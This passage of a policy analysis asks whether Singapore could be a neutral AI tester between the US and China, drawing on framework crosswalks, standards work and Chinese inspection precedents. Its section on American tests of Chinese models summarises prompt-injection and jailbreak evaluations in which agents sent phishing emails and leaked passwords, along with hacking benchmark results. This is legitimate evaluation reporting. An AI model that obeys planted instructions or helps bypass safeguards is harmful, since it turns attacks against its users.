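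Singapore's staff would still have to make some judgments, because no protocol covers everything. If a model gets into the practice network by crashing a server, which the rules neither allow nor forbid, somebody has to decide whether that counts as a success. Safeguards can make such decisions rarer and put them on the record, but a biased tester can still skew each one slightly. Singapore's institute has some useful experience, since it has already put a foreign company's model and its own secret questions through a double-blind test.

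The stronger the safeguards, the less it matters who hosts the test, which weakens the case for Singapore. Switzerland could also offer a building, a statute and competent staff, and it does not host an American naval logistics command. Singapore's main remaining advantage would be its willingness, because its ministers are asking for this kind of work and few other governments are. That may be enough to get a first trial, but a rival host could catch up within a year or two.

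### If the two powers tested each other

The United States and the Soviet Union mostly checked each other's nuclear weapons through their own national institutions, while the IAEA dealt with civilian material. Some proposals for AI also have the rival powers check each other directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that supports independent efforts by the United States and China to verify compliance and makes them the first members of its governing council. Each power would rely on its own experts, who would have strong reason to search carefully for violations.

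Enclaves would also ease the main drawback of direct testing, which is that a rival's experts would see too much. A Chinese institute could send encrypted questions to an American model and get back a score without seeing the weights, and the American company would not see the questions. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from a meeting on AI verification, mentions that such methods could even protect classified tests. The American government is already interested in the technology, since CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined to research it, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. These techniques would make Singapore easier to trust, but they might also make a Singaporean tester unnecessary.

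A third country would still have a role when the two sides disagreed. If a Chinese institute said an American model had failed and CAISI said it had passed, other governments would have no good reason to believe either. Singapore could repeat the test while both sides watched, and its finding would at least not come from one of the two parties. It could also hold the equipment between tests, so that neither power could tamper with it alone.

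Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, members flew over each other's territory with sensors that all of them had certified, and the country being overflown could inspect the aircraft beforehand or insist on supplying its own. A similar arrangement for AI might let Chinese and American testers examine each other's models in Singapore, on machines that both sides had inspected, while Singapore kept the records and settled disputes about procedure. The testers could begin with an old model and harmless questions, much as American and Soviet scientists tried out methods for measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988.

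## What the mappings of AI Verify to American and Chinese frameworks show

Before the United States and China could approve a test protocol, they would have to agree on what counts as a fault in an AI system, and each already has its own documents on that. Singapore and the United States linked AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, to an American framework in October 2023, and it has since been linked to a Chinese one. Such mappings exist mainly to save compliance departments work. They are weak evidence for a sceptic in Beijing who thinks Singapore tests AI by American standards, or for an admirer of Singapore who thinks it favours neither side.

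### How the 2023 mapping works

A mapping, or crosswalk, lists each requirement in one framework alongside any items in another that require much the same thing. The American framework here, the NIST AI RMF, has four parts. Govern covers a company's policies and lines of responsibility, Map covers where a system will be used and whom it could harm, Measure covers assessing those risks, and Manage covers acting on them. NIST (2023) splits the four parts into 19 categories and lists AI Verify items beside every one.

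The first category, GOVERN 1, is that a company's policies and procedures on AI risk are in place, transparent and effective. The mapping matches it to 17 entries from AI Verify. Three are on reproducibility (whether somebody could re-create the system and get consistent output), three on security and three on fairness. Safety and robustness have two each. Transparency, data governance, human oversight and "organisational considerations" have one each, though "organisational considerations" is not one of AI Verify's 11 principles.

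The numbering shows how much of AI Verify counts towards each category. An entry with three numbers, such as Safety 4.1.1, refers to a single process check, while one with two, such as Fairness 7.2, covers every check under that criterion, according to *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington. A company that has completed AI Verify can use the documents it filed for the 17 entries as evidence that it meets GOVERN 1. It still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, because AI Verify does not give a pass or fail result.

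The matches are loose. For example, the mapping pairs one accountability check, 9.1.1, with both GOVERN 4, which covers a company culture that takes AI risk seriously, and GOVERN 5, which covers dealing with other people involved with the system. The forum attributes this to a difference in purpose, since NIST's framework guides risk management and AI Verify assesses a system and the practices behind it.

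The mapping also leaves out AI Verify's technical tests, because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them with. The test results can still be useful to a company following the American framework, which suggests, for example, comparing a model's error rates between groups of people. But the 2023 document links Singapore's questionnaire to American guidance without changing the tests. If AI Verify's software finds that a model makes mistakes on 3% of men and 5% of women, it would have found the same rates without Singapore's work with NIST.

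### The 2025 mapping for generative AI

In 2023 AI Verify suited older kinds of AI, such as a model that sorts loan applications, and did not cover chatbots. IMDA later extended it, and in May 2025 published a second mapping, to the profile NIST wrote in 2024 to apply its framework to generative AI.

IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is much more detailed than the earlier table. It matches each of more than 200 actions suggested by NIST with at least one AI Verify item. The first action is to develop and use generative AI in line with the law, including privacy and copyright law, and IMDA matches it with a single check under data governance.

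Every American action in the table has a counterpart in AI Verify, perhaps partly because the matching was generous. One item, Accountability 9.10.1, appears beside 19 different American actions, and a company that has satisfied it may not have done all 19. No row is matched to reproducibility, although it is one of AI Verify's 11 principles. The rows follow NIST's list, so anything that Singapore asks for and NIST doesn't has no row. The table therefore gives a rough idea of how much of the American profile AI Verify covers, but not the reverse.

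NIST was also less involved in the 2025 mapping. *Crosswalk Documents*, the web page where it lists such tables, names NIST as the provider of the 2023 mapping and IMDA as the provider of the 2025 one. NIST warns there that a listing does not mean that it endorses the other framework, or that either framework covers everything in the other. Its staff check that a table describes the American framework accurately, that the other document is free online and that nobody is advertising a product. None of these conditions concerns nationality, so a Chinese institute could in theory submit a table.

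### The mapping with CAICT

Singapore and China agreed in June 2024 to improve their understanding of each other's AI governance frameworks. In December 2025 Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told reporters in Chongqing that China wanted to better understand Singapore's experience with AI Verify, according to Prime Minister's Office Singapore's *DPM Gan Kim Yong at the Q&A Segment for the Media Wrap-up* (2025). By the time of Prime Minister Wong's visit to China the following November, IMDA and CAICT, the Chinese research institute, had finished mapping their AI governance frameworks to each other, Yew reported, citing an IMDA factsheet. The mapping could help businesses that operate in both markets avoid duplicating compliance work.

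Yew does not name the Chinese framework or say whether the table is public. Singapore's framework was probably AI Verify, because Yew adds that AI Verify has "also" been mapped to NIST's framework. Candidates for the Chinese framework include the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the guidance of the CAC, and CAICT's own AI evaluation schemes. The choice matters because the committee's framework is closer to the regulator. Without the text of the table, it is impossible to tell how much the two frameworks overlap or what the two bodies left out.

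China's reasons are also unclear. The Chinese summary of Premier Li's talks with Wong, the CAC's notice of its meeting with IMDA, and Xinhua's report on the bilateral council all omit the mapping. CAICT's other work suggests a possible reason. In October 2026, it and the China Institute of International Studies, a foreign ministry think tank, published a study of how China governs AI (*中国的人工智能行业治理：理念、实践和意义*), with the stated aim of promoting international exchange on AI rules. Explaining Chinese rules to foreigners seems to be part of CAICT's job, and a mapping would fit that job without requiring any Chinese regulator to change anything.

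| | October 2023 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other framework | NIST's general framework for AI risk | NIST's profile for generative AI | A Chinese AI governance framework that Yew does not name |
| Foreign body | NIST, a government standards agency, which provided the table | NIST, though IMDA provided the table | CAICT, a state research institute |
| Subjects covered | 19 broad categories, from company policy to the handling of known risks | More than 200 specific actions | Unclear without the table |
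| Purpose, according to Singapore | To cut the cost of meeting several sets of requirements | To help companies meet AI safety obligations in both countries | To save companies in both markets from duplicate compliance work |

The mappings have much the same business purpose, but they are described in different political language. The AI Verify Foundation presented the 2023 mapping as a signal that Singapore and the United States shared a "common goal" of encouraging innovation while limiting its risks. In 2025 it said the new mapping reaffirmed the alignment between the two countries' frameworks. Yew describes the Chinese mapping less warmly, as part of an effort to help businesses navigate different frameworks. A Chinese official might notice the difference in tone, although the reporter's wording could account for some of it.

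Neither NIST nor CAICT regulates AI companies. This matters mainly in China, where CAICT cannot waive the CAC's requirements for chatbots. The United States has no national AI law and no general approval process in which a Singapore test could count. The CAC's staff could ignore the table or, at best, use it to see which parts of their assessment overlap with checks that a company has already done for AI Verify.

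### Dependence and even-handedness

Singapore announced AI Verify in May 2022 and NIST published its own framework in January 2023, so the dates don't support the idea that Singapore took its framework from the Americans. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, NIST was still organising public working groups on its framework when AI Verify came out, and NIST and its Singaporean counterpart began working together from that point.

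Mappings like these are common. NIST lists mappings to Japanese and Korean guidelines and to several international standards. In June 2024, Singapore mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, according to Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). China takes part in the body that wrote that standard.

The growth of AI Verify between its two American mappings offers a better case for American influence. The 2023 table refers to safety criteria numbered up to 4.6 and accountability criteria up to 9.5. In the 2025 table they reach 4.10 and 9.12. IMDA apparently added many items when it extended AI Verify to chatbots, and NIST published its profile for generative AI during the same period. If IMDA's staff consulted the profile as they wrote the new items, American ideas about what to check will have shaped Singapore's questions.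 It would have been reasonable to use such a long list from a respected agency, but a Chinese critic could fairly call it influence, and could measure it by comparing the old and new versions of AI Verify with the profile.

Changes to NIST's framework could also test whether Singapore follows American politics. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. GOVERN 3, one of the 19 categories in the 2023 mapping, covers diversity, equity and inclusion in a company's workforce. If NIST cut that category and AI Verify kept its own items on inclusion and the environment, Singapore would look independent. If AI Verify instead dropped those subjects a few months after NIST did, the charge of dependence would be much stronger.

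The Chinese mapping is modest evidence that Singapore is open to both sides. It also counts against the Chinese sceptic's view. CAICT, a state institute in Beijing, worked with IMDA three years after the first American mapping, so it evidently didn't think that Singapore's link with NIST had made its framework useless to China.

But mapping AI Verify to both powers' frameworks doesn't show that Singapore is even-handed. The American tables are public, so anyone can check their matches, but nobody can judge whether the Chinese table is equally thorough without seeing it too. Even if it were, the three tables would only show that Singapore can describe its checks in terms both powers use, which it could do while favoring one side. Singapore's conduct after a test that embarrassed Washington or Beijing would be far better evidence of fairness than the mappings.

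### Why a mapping does not make anyone accept a result

If a company has tested its chatbot with AI Verify in Singapore and now wants to offer it in China, a mapping could help its staff find the Singapore documents that answer a Chinese question. The company would then apply to the CAC, whose officials could ask it to repeat every test.

A mutual recognition agreement would change what those officials had to do. Under one, each government promises to accept reports from approved laboratories in the other country, usually on tests against the importing country's own rules. Under an Asia-Pacific arrangement for telecoms equipment, for instance, a laboratory in Singapore can test a device against American requirements and the American authorities can accept its report. The agreement has to specify which products and rules it covers, how laboratories are approved, and how a government can challenge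 a laboratory it no longer trusts. A mapping needs none of these terms because neither government promises to accept the other's test reports. Even the small pilot in which Singapore and Shanghai recognise each other's digital certificates requires more of China than a mapping does.

Singapore has already led work on a similar mapping with China, a guide that compares ASEAN's contract clauses for sending data across borders with China's. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How*, called it the first mapping of China's frameworks with other jurisdictions and said that it would make contracts easier to negotiate, particularly for small companies. Tan did not say that either side would accept the other's clauses. The guide saves lawyers some time but doesn't change what the regulator requires. A company that relies on China's standard contract to send personal data abroad still has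 to use the Chinese text and file it with the local branch of the CAC. At the same meeting, Tan described a separate guide to Singapore's and China's data rules as a "translation tool", a description that would also fit a mapping between AI frameworks.

Shared standards do not guarantee that one country will accept another's tests. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, began withdrawing recognition from some laboratories because it judged that the Chinese government controlled them. Those laboratories had been testing devices against the commission's own technical rules. Beijing could object to a Singapore laboratory on similar grounds, however closely AI Verify matched a Chinese framework.

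### The same answer under different rules

A mapping can also hide a disagreement when both frameworks use the same word for different things. China's rules on what a chatbot may say are the clearest example. The stated purposes of its binding 2023 measures on generative AI include safeguarding China's national interests, according to a Future of Privacy Forum commentary on the final text. The measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermines national unity.

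The standards committee set numerical thresholds for these rules in 2024. Under its technical requirements, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

A table could correctly match headings such as "safety" or "reliability" in two frameworks without showing that assessors might grade the same answer differently under each. Suppose a tester asks two chatbots what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. One gives an accurate account, including the killing of civilians by soldiers, and the other declines to answer. An ordinary test of factual accuracy would give the point to the first chatbot, but a Chinese assessor would probably give it to the second.

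The American profile has the same problem. Its first action, to obey the applicable law, would require a company in China to enforce the Chinese content rules. But when CAISI, the US government's evaluator, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it counted it against them when they repeated official Chinese narratives that it considered misleading. If Singapore put questions on these topics in a test for both powers, it would have to choose one power's marking scheme and would probably offend the other.

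Labelling is a less political example. The CAC oversees several sets of rules on labelling AI-made content, the legality of training data and the protection of minors, while Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). An image generator that adds no labels could do well in Singapore's bias and reliability tests and still be illegal to offer to the public in China.

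Despite these differences, the two governments would agree on a lot. Neither wants a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb or to leak someone's medical records. They should disagree even less about a hacking test, because political views don't affect whether a model gets into the practice network. So the content rules are a serious obstacle to recognition, in which the CAC would accept Singapore's results for a chatbot on sale in China. They would matter much less if Beijing wanted to rely on a Singapore finding about what an American model could do to Chinese computers, although Beijing would still have its other reasons to doubt the finding.

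### A standard that both powers can help write

Singapore could avoid choosing between American and Chinese documents by testing to an international standard. It has proposed one for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. The proposal was on the agenda when the international committee for AI standards met in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were due to attend, and Enterprise Singapore (2026) lists the United States and China among the participants.

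Singapore's proposed standard builds on the AI Verify toolkit, IMDA's starter kit for testing applications based on language models, and its testing sandbox, according to w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026). China could complain that Singapore is trying to make the world adopt its methods, some of which it developed with American colleagues, and point out that an American organisation runs the committee's secretariat. But China has more influence over a draft standard than over AI Verify, which IMDA can change whenever it likes. Each national body can propose changes to each draft and has one vote. A final draft normally needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it, so neither China nor the United States can block or pass a text alone.

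Writing a standard often takes about three years, and even a finished one would settle only part of the argument. It could specify how testers should choose questions, repeat a test and report the uncertainty in a score, so that laboratories in Singapore and Shanghai could compare results. Such a standard may be achievable because it would not have to define which answers are wrong. The United States and China could agree on how to count a chatbot's refusals without agreeing on what it should refuse.

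A standard for methods could also use an existing system for recognising laboratories. Accreditation bodies in Singapore, China and the United States have long belonged to an international arrangement under which each treats laboratories accredited by the others as equally competent. If they began accrediting laboratories for the new standard, a Singapore test report could carry a mark of competence that China's own accreditation body recognises. The CAC could still reject the report, as the American telecoms regulator did with laboratories it did not trust. China often adopts international standards as national ones, sometimes with changes. If it adopted this one without changing the test methods, and the CAC cited it in its requirements, Chinese companies would have to test their chatbots by a method that began in Singapore.

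## What China has let outsiders test or inspect

China has opened sensitive places to foreign inspectors before, some of whom worked for an American regulator. Letting outsiders test its AI models would be a bigger concession than following an international standard, because under a standard China's own laboratories could do the testing and no foreigner would have to see a Chinese model. If Beijing would refuse every outside tester, Singapore's agreements with the Pentagon would hardly matter, because a Swiss or Brazilian laboratory would be refused too.

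### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and has inspectors check that its members have none. Some ingredients of nerve agents also go into pesticides and flame retardants, so the inspectors visit ordinary factories as well as military sites. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China took an active part in negotiating the treaty. China ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it came into force.

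Every member declares which of its plants make or use the listed chemicals above certain amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, then chooses plants to visit and gives a few days' notice. Its inspectors walk through the plant, compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of anything banned. Officials from the host government go with them, and the government can reject particular inspectors in advance.

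By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, which China Daily says is more than any other member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). These numbers don't prove that China is unusually open, because its chemical industry is the largest in the world and, according to a Chinese paper that the OPCW (2023) circulated, it also had the most declared facilities. Still, Chinese officials have long experience of showing foreigners enough of a factory to settle a question without showing them everything, and AI inspections would need the same skill.

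The pandemic interrupted the visits, and in July 2022 the OPCW's director-general blamed China for the delay in resuming them. China's delegation to the OPCW (2022) replied that the accusation was inconsistent with the facts and asked the organisation to respect China's Covid controls.

China also benefits from the treaty, which obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its troops left in China at the end of the Second World War. China's delegation to the OPCW (2026) complained in March that Japan had missed the deadline four times. If China left the treaty, it would weaken its claim on Japan and could no longer trade some chemicals with members.

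DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, is among the laboratories that the OPCW has designated to analyse samples. China therefore belongs to a treaty under which a defence laboratory in a US-aligned country could examine a Chinese sample. But the OPCW would choose the laboratory and send the sample to at least one other, and it has also designated laboratories in China. DSO is not publicly known to have made any finding about China.

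These routine inspections cover only sites that China has declared. The treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. An AI agreement would raise the same problem with undeclared data centres, and nobody knows how China would respond to a surprise inspection.

### American audit inspectors in Hong Kong

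American law requires a regulator called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. China would not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in China, partly because their working papers might contain state secrets. *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement* (Sassi, Hung and Leung, 2022) traces the stalemate to 2012, when American officials brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest accounting firms.

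In December 2020, Congress passed a law that would force companies off American exchanges if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row. About US$1.5 trillion in securities faced delisting, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations*. On 26 August 2022, China's finance ministry and securities regulator signed an agreement with the PCAOB on inspecting and investigating audit firms.

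The agreement gave the PCAOB sole discretion to choose which firms and audits to examine, without consulting the Chinese side, according to the board's *Fact Sheet: China Agreement* (2022). Mondaq adds that inspectors could see the audit papers without redactions. The board's chair, Erica Williams, was cautious about whether China would keep its word and stressed that the access was complete "on paper" (*China-Based Companies*, 2022).

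China kept some control over the inspections. Its regulators said they would pass documents to the Americans and take part in interviews. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong, although one of the two firms they examined was on the mainland. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Beijing may have wanted to keep their auditors' papers away from the inspectors.

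More than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board declared that it had received complete access. In reports published in May 2023, it said that in seven of the eight audits it examined, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. Later that year it fined three Chinese and Hong Kong firms a total of US$7.9 million. China did not end the arrangement, which suggests that it can tolerate unwelcome findings from an American regulator if the alternative is bad enough.

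These inspections are the most encouraging precedent for Singapore, because China accepted inspectors who worked for a regulator in the United States, its rival. But the companies were subject to inspection because they had chosen to sell shares in New York, and Beijing could withdraw any company from the exchange if its papers were too sensitive. If Beijing withdrew a frontier model to protect it, the model would not be tested.

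### The sea and the virus

China refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration that led to its 2016 quarrel with Singapore, even though it had helped negotiate the treaty behind the case, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China ratified the convention in 1996, and in 2006 used a clause that lets members exclude certain disputes, including those over maritime boundaries, from compulsory settlement. When the Philippines brought its case in 2013, China argued that the tribunal had no authority because the dispute was about sovereignty and boundaries. The tribunal decided that it could hear most of the claims and went ahead without China.

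China lost little by refusing. The tribunal could not enforce its ruling, and within months a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, set it aside in the hope of Chinese investment.

In the search for the origins of Covid-19, China accepted one study and refused the next. Early in 2021, a team organised by the World Health Organization (WHO) spent four weeks in Wuhan, half of it in quarantine. China and the WHO had agreed on the terms beforehand, and the joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members. The international members asked for raw data on 174 early cases and received mostly summaries. The team's report in March called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, but the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the possibility needed more investigation.

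In July, Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in the area where the first known cases appeared. Six days later, Zeng Yixin, a Chinese vice-minister of health, said China could not accept the plan, which he said showed disrespect for common sense and arrogance towards science. Chinese officials wanted the search to move to other countries. A new WHO advisory group reported in 2025 that China had still not supplied much of the information it had asked for.

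China helped design the study it accepted and supplied half the team, whereas the WHO's staff drew up the plan it refused. That plan would have put Chinese laboratories under suspicion of causing a disaster that had killed millions of people. An AI test would rarely expose China to blame on that scale, although an inquiry into a serious accident with a Chinese model might.

### The neutral nations in Korea

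The armistice of July 1953 stopped the fighting in Korea between the United Nations Command, led by the United States, and the armies of North Korea and China. Each side feared that the other would use the pause to build up its forces, so they agreed not to bring in reinforcements and to replace worn-out weapons only one for one, with weapons of the same type. Someone had to check that both sides kept to these limits.

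The negotiators gave the job to a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. They defined a neutral nation as one whose forces had not fought in Korea. The Soviet Union qualified under that definition, and the Chinese and North Koreans proposed it, but the Americans objected. In the end, each side named two countries it could trust. The United Nations Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the Chinese and North Koreans chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both communist allies of the Soviet Union.

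The commission had 20 inspection teams. Five were to watch ports of entry in the North and five in the South, and the other ten were to stay mobile and investigate reported violations. Each team had at least four officers, half from each pair of countries.

The inspections worked badly from the start. Swiss and Swedish officers complained that their Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues blocked investigations in the North, where aircraft and other arms were arriving by routes the teams did not watch. In the South, the Americans suspected the Polish and Czechoslovak officers of spying. South Korean President Syngman Rhee wanted the teams out, and in August 1955 crowds tried to storm their compounds, which American soldiers were guarding.

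In June 1956 the United Nations Command suspended the inspections in the South, and the teams withdrew from the North soon afterwards. A year later the Command announced that it would no longer observe the limit on new weapons, saying the other side had broken it. The United States moved nuclear weapons into South Korea in January 1958. The commission remained at the border, where Swiss and Swedish officers still serve. North Korea expelled the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995.

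Choosing inspectors in pairs got both sides to agree to inspections. China accepted Swiss and Swedish officers in North Korea because Polish and Czechoslovak officers served alongside them. But the commission had no way to break a two-two tie, so either pair could block a finding, and the Polish and Czechoslovak members had little reason to report a violation by their allies.

The armistice also set up a commission to look after prisoners of war who did not want to go home. It had the same four members plus India, which chaired it, and decided by majority vote. It too caused a lot of bitterness, but India's vote could break a tie, and the commission finished its work within a few months.

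An AI version might pair CAISI, the American evaluator, with a Chinese institute and put Singapore in India's place. One candidate for the Chinese institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad. Its leading figures include Xue Lan, who helped plan the Singapore Consensus, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. A test score is easier to reproduce than a harbour search, so the two institutes might disagree less often than the officers in Korea did. But Singapore's vote would matter only when they disagreed, which is when Beijing would care most about Singapore's ties to the United States.

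### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who wrote the terms | Equal treatment | Cost of refusing | China's control over place and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean commission, accepted in 1953 | China and its opponents | Same limits and two members for each side | Continued war | Inspections mostly at agreed ports in North Korea |
| Chemical inspections, accepted since 1997 | China and many other states | Same rules for all members | Lost trade and a weaker claim on Japan | Chinese escorts and a right to reject inspectors |
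| Audit inspections, accepted in 2022 | China and the United States, under pressure from an American law | Reciprocal on paper | About US$1.5 trillion in securities at risk of delisting | Work in Hong Kong, with documents passing through Chinese regulators |
| South China Sea case, refused from 2013 | China helped write the treaty but denied that it covered the case | Same rules for all members | Mostly criticism | None over the hearing |
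| Second Covid study, refused in 2021 | WHO staff | Laboratory audits centred on Wuhan | Mostly criticism | Less than in the first study |

The clearest difference between the cases is that China had more to lose by refusing in the three it accepted than in those it refused. In those three, it also had some control over the location and the data. Helping to write the terms seems to matter less, since China helped write the law of the sea treaty and still rejected the tribunal. All three cases it accepted involved equal treatment, but that treaty also treats its members alike.

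Five cases are far too few to show which condition determines whether China accepts outside testing or inspection. They span seven decades and very different governments in Beijing, and a different set of cases might suggest a different answer. Both refusals also involved blame or territory, so China may have refused mainly for those reasons rather than because it had little to lose by refusing.

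China currently loses little by refusing foreign AI tests, because no government makes a Chinese developer submit to one before publishing a model. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes a debate in Washington about restricting Chinese models. If a large market admitted only models that an outside laboratory had tested, Chinese companies would have a similar reason to cooperate to the one they had in 2022. They might well prefer a laboratory in Singapore to an American one. Beijing would probably still want the test to take place in Hong Kong or on the mainland, and would want American companies to face the same test.

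### American tests of Chinese models

The US government already tests Chinese AI without Beijing's cooperation. In September 2025 CAISI published results for three models from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, and four American models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

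The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI gave the models control of simulated computer systems and planted malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on the leading American models, and some sent phishing emails or handed over passwords. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

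Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as a contest between American and "adversary" AI and said it showed American dominance. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's own warnings that the measurements had known limitations and did not establish that any model was better in general. Readers in Beijing would probably remember Lutnick's account rather than these warnings.

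In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but scored 40% on one hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Its answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% in English, so a laboratory that tested only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

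DeepSeek V4 Pro did better. CAISI (2026) judged in May that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, close to the 96% scored by GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best public model. The gap was much wider on abstract puzzles that DeepSeek could not have trained on, where V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. DeepSeek's own report had put V4 level with American models that were two months old.

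CAISI made some effort to be fair. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 cost less to use than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. But one of the tests V4 did badly on was CAISI's own unpublished set of programming tasks, which Chinese engineers cannot check.

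The next major test was of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. A week later, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and its British counterpart reported that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

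Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, and the two institutes said the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the estimate was uncertain. A laboratory in Singapore would face similar limits with any model it could reach only through the developer's service.

### What Beijing objected to

The Chinese government's best-known complaints from this period were about accusations of copying, not test scores. On 22 July, the day before the K3 assessment came out, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's technology through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that China opposed turning technology and trade into political tools (Phoenix TV, 2026).

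China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but said the practice was widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). When American agencies repeated the charge in September, the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the charge to suppress Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

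China is not known to have punished CAISI or anyone who works for it. If Beijing can tolerate tests by an American agency whose minister calls Chinese AI the work of an adversary, it would probably tolerate quieter tests by Singapore. But it might expect better of Singapore, as a friend, and it has more ways to hurt Singapore, a small trading country that would feel a boycott the United States could ignore.

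Whether China accepted a test would also depend on its subject. If a report found that K3 gives bad medical advice, Moonshot might lose some customers. A report that K3's answers closely resembled Claude's could become evidence for American sanctions, and Beijing could easily say that Singapore had published it because of GIC's stake in Anthropic.

### An equal seat, and an organisation in Shanghai

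China says it wants international rules for AI but objects to the United States setting them. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, describes China's aim as an equal role in setting standards. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance.

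Guo rejected the idea of a race against authoritarian states but did not reject testing. Singapore would still have to choose its partners carefully. If a project began with Anthropic's list of dangers and only later invited Chinese developers to submit their models, it would look to Beijing like the arrangement it had just complained about. If Chinese experts helped choose the dangers and write the questions, China would find it harder to explain a refusal.

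China has set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and invited Singapore to join. The 29 founding members signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says that WAICO will be based in Shanghai and will aim to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. AsiaOne counts ten African and 12 Asian countries among the founders. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

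Singapore did not sign in July and was still undecided in September. Several neighbours have already joined, Indonesia and Laos as founders and Brunei and Vietnam in the second group. Vietnam has a dispute with China in the South China Sea, so joining does not seem to require agreeing with Beijing on everything.

WAICO's published aims do not include testing models. It could add testing later, and Beijing might then prefer it to Singapore for checking Chinese systems. Washington would be very unlikely to trust a body based in Shanghai with no American member, so WAICO could not easily replace a tester that had to satisfy both powers. Singapore might become more acceptable to Beijing by joining WAICO and offering to help with testing methods, although the draft American letter on rival initiatives suggests that this could hurt its relations with Washington.

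Chinese companies already accept some foreign checks on AI. In March 2026 SGS, a Swiss inspection company, certified that Huawei's management of AI met an international standard, after an audit that covered nearly 100 sites (China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026)). The auditors did not have to test what Huawei's models could do. Still, Huawei went to a foreign firm because it wanted a certificate that foreign customers would believe. The same article lists getting test reports that foreign regulators trust as one of the hurdles Chinese AI still faces.

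### Chinese law and the sale of Manus

Even a willing Chinese developer could not simply send an unreleased model to Singapore, because three sets of rules might apply and officials have a good deal of freedom in interpreting them.

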